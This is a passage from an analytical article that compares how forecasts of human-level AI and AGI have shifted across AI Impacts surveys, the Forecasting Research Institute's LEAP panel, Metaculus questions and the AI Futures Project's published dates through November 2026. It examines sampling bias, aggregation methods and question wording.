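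He also combined the curves differently, taking the middle value of everyone's probabilities for each year, where Grace and colleagues take the mean. In the example with three respondents, this gives 10 years both before and after the sceptic changes her mind. The middle value reflects the typical respondent and isn't affected by people at the extremes, which can be a disadvantage too. If a well-informed 40% of researchers suddenly expected HLMI within five years, the middle value might hardly move, while the mean would shift straight away. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that his choice is an improvement.

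(He considered a third method, which averages odds instead of probabilities and gives more weight to people who are very sure. If one person says 1% and another 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, and it only falls to 5.05% if the first person says 0.1%. With the odds method, the result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% pulls the whole result down to zero, and many respondents give 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use it here.)

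Treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question was the change with the largest effect. Adamczewski pooled the answers, with equal weight for each question. The pooled curve gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. His method gives almost the same median years as the original one when applied to either question alone, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the FAOL answers.

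Pooling makes sense if the questions are about the same event. It is less convincing if the FAOL answers come from people who had just been thinking about the last job to be automated, since the pooled date then depends on how much weight one gives to a questionable set of answers. Adamczewski says he is moderately confident in this step. He defends it on the practical grounds that people will remember one number anyway, and if there are two they will choose the one they like.

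Finally, he showed how much respondents disagreed, which can't be seen from the narrow band around the average in earlier charts. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

He advises against quoting the 50% year by itself. He suggests that a short summary give two points on the curve, such as "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and "probably" (80%) by 2103, and that a longer one add the range of opinion. This is good advice for describing what researchers expect, but measuring whether their expectations have changed requires the same calculation for every survey round. So far, only the older method has a published series going back to 2016.

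### Who is in the sample

The largest drop in the HLMI date, from 2060 to 2047, came in the 2023 survey, when AI Impacts also expanded its sample from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues could check whether the added venues caused the drop, because 58% of the 2023 sample had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues. Between people from the original and the added venues, the HLMI dates differed by a quarter of a year and the FAOL dates by about six years. The paper doesn't make clear which group gave earlier dates, but even if the added group did, the new venues would explain almost none of the 13-year drop in HLMI and no more than about six years of the 48-year drop in FAOL.

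A sample can also change because different people choose to reply. When Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that, with a response rate of 15%, researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the survey. The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10%.

Grace replies to this objection in a later AI Impacts post, mostly about the risk questions, but several of her points also apply to dates. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Of those who answer at least one, 95% reach the end, up from 73% in 2022. If the topic put off a certain kind of researcher, one would expect more people to leave once they see what the survey is about. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts don't dominate the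 sample.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. These differences affect the dates only if the groups also have different timelines, and citation counts, for example, had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts.

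Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but they were only 84% as likely as average to reply. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region AI Impacts knew, and these figures imply that they would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier. Shifts in the regional mix also can't explain the trend, because even going from a sample with nobody who had studied in Asia to one where everybody had studied there would move the date by only 11 years.

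Some direct evidence suggests that new respondents don't change the results much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey that recontacted people from the 2016 survey and added new researchers. The newcomers had similar views to the 2016 respondents, and the whole group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. That fits the flat period between 2016 and 2022, though the definition was slightly easier to meet because it also included machines that can do "almost every" human task.

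The most important gap in the sample is probably the shortage, which Portfolio reports, of people from the companies building the most advanced systems, who may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the big AI companies. The group is small, and doubting explosive growth isn't the same as expecting HLMI late, but the finding is consistent with company researchers expecting faster progress.

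Their absence has a limited effect on the averaged curve. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the sample, all of them are missing, and each is certain that HLMI will arrive before 2040. If AI Impacts added them to the 2023 survey, the average would reach 50% in the year it now reaches 44%, perhaps three to five years earlier than 2047. The true effect is likely smaller, since some of these people still publish and not all of them are so confident.

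### How much of the shift since 2022 is real

The HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. The first 13 years of that 18-year shift are hard to attribute to changes in method, because AI Impacts asked the same questions and processed the answers the same way in both rounds, and the new venues made almost no difference.

The calculation didn't cause the drop either. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using Yuen's test, which ignores the most extreme answers. They applied it to the raw 50% dates from people who named years, without fitting any curves. By this comparison, HLMI was 12.5 years closer in 2023 than in 2022, with a margin of error from 7.6 to 17.4 years. A little over a year had passed between the surveys, so the date itself moved about 11 years earlier. The drop therefore didn't come from a few extreme sceptics becoming less extreme, as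 in the example with three respondents. For FAOL, the same comparison gives 37.5 years, with a margin from 13 to 62. FAOL dates clearly came closer, but the figure of 48 years could be far off.

The last five years of the shift are less certain. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but this shouldn't affect the HLMI date, since the code reproduces 2047 for the 2023 survey when it follows the old method. (For FAOL it gives 2110 instead of 2116, so up to six of the 18 years by which FAOL moved in that round could come from a change of software.)

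The lower response rate is a bigger concern. A drop from 15% to 10% is equivalent to losing a third of the people who were willing to answer in 2023. That loss could move the HLMI date from 2047 to 2042 without anyone changing their mind, but only if the people who left expected HLMI much later than those who stayed. The 2023 curve gives HLMI a roughly 42% chance by 2042. For the remaining two-thirds to give it an average chance of 50% by then, the third who left would have to average about 25%. A difference that large is possible, but nothing in the comparison of people who did and didn't reply in 2023 suggests that willingness to answer is so closely tied to timelines.

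The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies probably biases the results in the other direction. If these people expect HLMI sooner than other researchers do, and each survey misses more of them than the last, then the later surveys' dates are too late and opinion has moved further than the published series shows.

A reasonable guess is that two or three of the 18 years come from how AI Impacts gathered and processed the answers. Even also excluding the whole five-year step between the 2023 and 2024 surveys would leave a shift of about ten years. The change between surveys is much more trustworthy than the dates themselves. AI Impacts could get 2040 or 2057 from the same researchers by rephrasing a question, but it also asked both versions in 2022, and researchers gave later dates then.

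## Expert panels asked more than once

Each AI Impacts survey reaches mostly new people, so asking the same people again is a more direct way to see whether opinions have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has done this since June 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). So far, though, the institute has repeated one broad question about AI's effect on society and seems to have asked for the date of AGI only once.

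### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys, or waves. Of these, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP invites the experts a policymaker would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and contributors to the largest models, whereas AI Impacts samples paper authors.

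The institute sends out a new wave of five or six questions roughly every month. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year and asks them to explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Murphy and colleagues write down in advance how they will determine the right answer to each question. Some questions can be settled with outside data, such as a benchmark score, and others by what LEAP's own panelists say when the question comes due. Panelists can win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that give them the best expected score for reporting what they believe. This works for a question about next year, but a prize payable in 2050 probably doesn't make anyone more careful.

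As with the AI Impacts surveys, some groups were more willing to take part than others. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the groups to correct for this, and their main results barely changed.

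They also found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. This is some, though not strong, evidence against the idea that AI Impacts gets late dates because it misses people at the leading companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the people there who expect AGI soonest may be the least willing to fill in a survey every month.

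The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. Comparing the same people's answers across waves removes the effect of newcomers, but it covers only those who stayed.

### AI's expected impact, rated twice

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in the summer of 2025 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and asked them again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in LEAP's eighth wave. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. The table gives the average probabilities from the second round, published in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first row is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

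| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (technology of the decade) or lower | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 (technology of the century) | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (technology of the millennium) | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (technology of the epoch) | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Each panelist divides 100% among the ten levels, and the institute calculates an expected level from this. For example, a panelist who gives 50% each to levels 8 and 9 has an expected level of 8.5.

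The institute could match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The experts' mean would rise by the same 0.20 if one in five moved up a full level and the rest didn't change their answers. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which closed roughly half of the gap between the groups.

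Most individual forecasts didn't change much. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. If these shares refer to the 264 matched panelists, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If large moves in both directions were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The rise in the mean also reflects many smaller moves, so it could still be real, but the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives no margin of error for it.

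The level that panelists considered most likely changed more clearly. Among matched experts, the share who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. Some of the experts who switched to "technology of the century" may have come down from level 9 or 10, which would help explain why the experts' mean rose so little.

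Panelists can also see the group's published results, so someone who moved towards the majority between the two waves may have been responding to colleagues' forecasts rather than to new evidence about AI.

The question fixes the year at 2040 and has panelists rate the size of the impact, so the ratings don't give a date for any milestone. A panelist whose median date for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050 might barely change her rating, because both dates fall after 2040. Another might keep her AGI date but raise her rating because companies are adopting existing systems faster than she expected.

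The top two levels come close to a forecast of transformative AI, since Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9. The average probability experts gave that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040 rose from 32% in the first wave to 35% in the eighth. These averages cover all the experts who answered each time, so a small part of the difference could come from changes in the panel. The probability of reaching at least level 8 rose more, from 63% to 70%. Over these nine months, experts became somewhat more confident that AI will matter as much as electricity by 2040, but hardly changed their view of whether it will be transformative by then.

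### The AGI question and its median of 2050

The 2050 in Lee's comparison of AGI predictions comes from LEAP's eighth wave. In full, the strict definition behind it requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. (A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as AI beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher standard for the AI to beat, though it says nothing about cost.)

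Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expect this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, which experts consider 80% likely. The probability of agreement by 2050 is therefore

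0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%

Experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, under the same assumption. We can convert these the same way.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises evenly from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, it reaches 62.5% around 2057. That date would be a year or so earlier if the curve rises quickly at first and then flattens, as such curves usually do.

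This calculation is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers, and no single expert may have given both. Suppose there are three panelists. The first is certain that AGI will come but gives it only a 25% chance by 2050. The second gives an 80% chance that it will ever come and a median year of 2050 if it does, so her overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The third gives AGI a 50% chance of ever coming and a 70% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, which makes 35% overall. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median year gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 35%. If panelists who are sure of AGI also tend to expect it early, the error will usually be smaller. Murphy and colleagues similarly warn that the range between the median lower quartile and the median upper quartile isn't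 an ordinary confidence interval.

Even so, 2057 is the better date to compare with the AI Impacts dates, which are unconditional. It is fifteen years later than the date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in December 2024, which was 2042, even though LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person. It is still earlier than the AI Impacts date for full automation of labor (2098). LEAP's date may be later than the HLMI date because its definition refers to occupations, which also drew later dates than tasks in the AI Impacts surveys. The requirement that a panel agree may also add a few years.

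We can't say whether LEAP's AGI date is moving, because no other wave seems to have included the question. The first three waves covered AI's progress and impact in 2030 and 2040, along with particular benchmarks and industries. The fifth included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on that wave gave a very different picture from its full report. The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, was about risks. The tenth, from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits such as longer lives and economic growth, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no AGI date.

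In both of those waves, the institute asked what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly by 2030. The answers show what panelists expect from each scenario, but not how likely they think it is. The eighth wave included a question about when rapid progress would arrive, but the institute's post doesn't give the results. Murphy and colleagues planned to start repeating earlier questions in LEAP's second year and to keep the panel going for at least three years, so the same people could give a second AGI date in 2027.

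### Forecasting what the panel will say

When the institute asks panelists to predict what their colleagues will say, it can check those predictions later. But the answers are also harder to interpret, as a question in the first wave showed.

That question described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but not transformative. The original version of Murphy and colleagues' paper stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

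The blogger titotal, following up an error that another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, had spotted, pointed out that panelists hadn't given probabilities for the scenarios. The institute had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The probability of rapid progress, the probability that most of the panel will call it rapid, and the share of the panel that will do so can be quite different.

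Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to choose it, because some people are easily impressed. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by their squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. A panelist who hadn't thought about scoring might have written 23%. titotal doubts that many people did the calculation at the end of a question more than three pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question. It is therefore unclear what the average of 23% measures.

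Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by 2030, so a panelist who expected less had no scenario to choose. Offering only ambitious options may also have raised panelists' expectations.

The institute corrected its paper to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal accepted that this is useful for measuring accuracy, but suggested also asking panelists directly what they believe. Both sides agreed that the mistake affected one question and did not invalidate the rest of the report.

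The AGI question from 2026 avoids the worst of this because panelists estimate the probability of a majority rather than a share of the votes. But their answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about their colleagues. A panelist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2045, and expects the others to take five years to admit it, should answer 2050. One who thinks an impressive system that falls short of the definition will win the others over should give a year earlier than her own. We can't separate the two forecasts using the institute's post. Any panel that votes in 2050 will also consist mostly of new members.

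### What superforecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and experts made long-range forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The institute reported in 2023 that the median superforecaster gave AGI about a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

In that tournament, AGI counted as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it existed. The test relied on one person's verdict instead of a panel majority, and it had no condition about cost or the 90th percentile. Bostrom's standard may well be easier to meet than LEAP's, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

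In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a median probability of about 3% that world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. Most of them evidently expected a system that Bostrom would call AGI to have a much smaller economic effect than what people usually call transformative AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after the tournament ended, so people disagree about whether its forecasts still count. One argument for setting them aside is that the forecasters hadn't seen the systems that led AI researchers to bring their HLMI date forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their short-range forecasts also underestimated AI progress, as Murphy and colleagues note. The argument for keeping them is that GPT-3 had already been available for two years, and that one popular product shouldn't change a careful forecast for 2100 very much. Superforecasters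 also have a record of accuracy that most AI researchers lack, although they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions.

LEAP's 2026 results show what a similar group thinks after more than three years of newer systems. Superforecasters now give AGI about an 80% chance by 2100, close to the 75% of 2022. Their chance by 2047 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, while a straight line between the 2022 figures for 2030 and 2050 gives 18% by then. The long-run forecast has changed little, but the probability for the next two decades has roughly doubled.

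The same comparison gives a rough idea of how far the even-odds date has moved. A straight line between the 2022 forecasts for 2050 and 2100 crosses 50% around 2077. The 2026 forecasts put the even-odds date around 2054 or 2055, if the superforecasters' upper quartile is as far from their median as the experts' is. That would be a shift of more than twenty years in less than four. The change of definition makes the exact size uncertain, but if LEAP's definition is harder to meet, the real shift is larger.

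This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years. It also warns that none of these forecasts seems especially reliable. It is harder to say when superforecasters changed their minds, because the two AGI forecasts are almost four years apart and the only repeat with matched panelists covers the last nine months and a different question.

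## Forecasts revised continually on Metaculus and by named forecasters

Researcher surveys and expert panels give only a few dates to compare. On Metaculus, anyone can change a forecast on any day, and a few full-time forecasters publish new dates every few months. Their records show which way opinion moved in 2025 and 2026, after the last AI Impacts survey. But comparing the dates alone isn't enough to tell the direction, because the Metaculus milestones are peculiar and the individual forecasters have changed their milestones over time.

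### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed that August. People usually call them the weak and strong questions. Both require a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
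| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large collection of exam questions |
| Problem solving | A top-quarter score in the maths section of the SAT, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Perception and control | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model car from written instructions |

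The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In the strong question's Turing test, the judges deliberately ask difficult questions. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the strong question called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which adds the condition that at least some humans must be able to complete every test.

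No official examiner runs these tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the weak question, accepts either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. A small panel votes if people disagree.

Parts of the weak question are out of date. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so on a strict reading it fails the maths test regardless of its ability. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, and AI companies have little reason to pay for a demonstration on a video game from 1984. A forecaster could believe that AI is improving very quickly and still give a late date because she doubts that anyone will run the tests.

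The model car requirement causes a similar problem in the strong question. An older copy of a Metaculus page puts weakly general AI in October 2027, the first superintelligent AI about 42 months after that, and the first general AI system in July 2032. Adding the 42 months puts superintelligence in spring 2031, more than a year before general AI. Different people answered the different questions, and medians don't strictly add up, but the most likely explanation is that few people think of a robot assembling a model Ferrari when they forecast superintelligence.

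### How the Metaculus medians moved

The table collects medians from copies of Metaculus pages made at different times.

| Date of the copy | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | – |
| Probably 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| By February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
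| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The entry for 2020 is rough. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) says that Metaculus forecasters then expected AGI in about 50 years, which matches the starting point 80,000 Hours gives. The two entries for early 2026 come from copies stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

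The entry marked "probably 2024" is undated, so its date is estimated from the number of forecasters shown on the page. The weak question had 1,523 forecasters in that copy, 1,674 at the end of August 2025 and about 1,800 eleven months later. If the number grew at the same rate before August 2025 as after it, the copy is from the summer of 2024. A slightly older Metaculus copy, with 1,516 forecasters, gives a median of November 2027, so the median was fairly stable around then. None of the dated copies comes from 2023. For the strong question, an early Metaculus copy with 1,421 forecasters gives a median of November 2031, while the copy with a median of April 2030 has 1,499 forecasters. The strong median therefore seems to have moved earlier at some point before March 2025, and then later again by the summer.

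On the weak question, forecasters said 2028 in October 2022 and August 2028 in July 2026, so the net change is close to zero. The remaining time fell from between five and six years to about two only because nearly four years had passed. The strong question's median moved almost forty years earlier between 2020 and about 2024, but hardly moved from then to July 2026. A claim that Metaculus timelines have shortened dramatically can therefore be true for the period since 2020 but not for the period since 2023.

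Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak median moved from April 2027 to August 2028, a delay of sixteen months in eleven months. Some of that shift would have happened even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that the system would exist by 9 January 2026, and when that date passed without one, that probability had to move to later dates.

From November 2025 to July 2026, the two medians also moved in opposite directions, the weak one nine months later and the strong one eight months earlier. Forecasters probably became more optimistic about AI and more doubtful that anyone would satisfy the weak question's outdated conditions, since a change in their view of AI progress alone should have moved both medians the same way. The strong question is probably the better guide to what they think about AI, even with its robot requirement, but it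 is noisy too. Its median moved seven months earlier in the 17 days between the February and March 2026 copies.

The mix of participants makes small changes even harder to interpret. Metaculus counts everyone who has ever made a forecast on a question but gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group of active users can shift the median while over a thousand old forecasts stay the same. Some users are also not entirely serious. Metaculus lets people vote on the factors that matter most for a question, and in October 2025, on the page for the weak question, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes, while a factor about published tests of long agent tasks had one.

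### Kokotajlo and Lifland from 2023 to August 2026

Individual forecasts avoid the problem of changing participants. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have published more dates, and more reasons for changing them, than almost anyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI in a blog post in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and got most of it right up to 2025. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project. Lifland was ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative. (The blog's author volunteered on the project, so he isn't a neutral judge of either man.)

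| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) or superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
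| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating. The superhuman coder is the group's older coding milestone. Lifland describes it as similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger.

The row for April 2025 belongs to *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI starts to speed up AI research substantially in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely single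 year. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than their median. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest over many later years, with less on each, 2027 is their most likely year but their median is later.

Many readers nevertheless took the title as the group's forecast. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, following the Guardian, reported that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January 2026 with a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed. Lifland's median had moved from 2030 to early 2032, and had never been 2027. Because the new milestone was a little easier than the old one, his timeline had lengthened by slightly more than those two years.

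Kokotajlo said the forecast moved later because things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group had also replaced its forecasting model on 31 December, so part of the shift may have come from a better calculation rather than slower AI progress.

The next change went the other way. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both automated-coder medians earlier by about a year and a half, and gave these reasons:

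- METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.
- Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that started in 2024.
- Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months. Both had used 5.5 months before.
- Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

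Kokotajlo's last reason, lowering the bar from three years to one, isn't a measurement. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brings his date forward by roughly six months. So perhaps a third of his shift came from the lower bar and the rest from faster progress towards it. Lifland's forecast moved just as much, although the group reports no such change for him, so the faster trend evidently mattered a great deal on its own.

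Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned evidence from outside their model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the group respects were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did, but the group put little weight on this because many other researchers expect it later.

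By August, Lifland and colleagues' timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Both had added two methods for estimating when coding will be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him more confident. But he had guessed those inputs, and the group admits in a footnote that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

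That update also changed what the dates mean. All of them now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's documentation had implied that its earlier forecasts allowed for such delays, but some authors had assumed there would be none. Anyone who had allowed for delays and then stopped would get an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI. This could account for some of the shift of five to seven months, but not for the much larger move in April, which came before the clarification.

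The forecasters differ more than their medians show. The table gives their full August ranges for when the automated coder will arrive, including those of Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own dates for the first time.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

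All three thought there was a 10% chance of an automated coder by the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo was almost sure that it would exist by 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2070. Lifland makes his forecast later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He did the same in 2025, when the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

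From April 2025 to August 2026, Lifland's coding date went from 2030 to early 2032 and back to January 2030. Comparing only the first and last dates shows little or no change, but a comparison starting in December 2025 shows the date moving two years earlier.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

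The group used a new headline milestone, so this update is hard to compare with its earlier ones. But a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder, so a median of 2027 for the researcher implies a median no later than 2027 for the coder. Lifland's date for the coder must have moved at least two years earlier since August, while Kokotajlo's may hardly have moved because it was already November 2027.

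The main reason was METR's report that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up, and thought a factor from 1.3 to 3 was plausible. The group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

A forecaster who sees something she thought that unlikely should change her mind a lot, if she can trust the observation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and that the company justified its redactions by calling the evidence proprietary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. The AI Futures Project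 published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it doubted they would change the main conclusions.

Some people who also expect AI to advance quickly think the group moved too far. In the newsletter post on these updates, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. thezvi also complains that forecasters should have made much of this update earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If that is right, part of November's jump was an overdue correction rather than a response to a sudden change in AI.

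Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's forecast has changed surprisingly little. In a published discussion with other forecasters in November 2023, he gave a median of four years, or 2027, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Automating all white-collar work is about the same milestone. He is the most bullish of the group, so his probability of reaching it before 2028 is presumably near the top of the 35% to 65% range, which would put his median back in 2027.

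### Cotra, Greenblatt and Samotsvety

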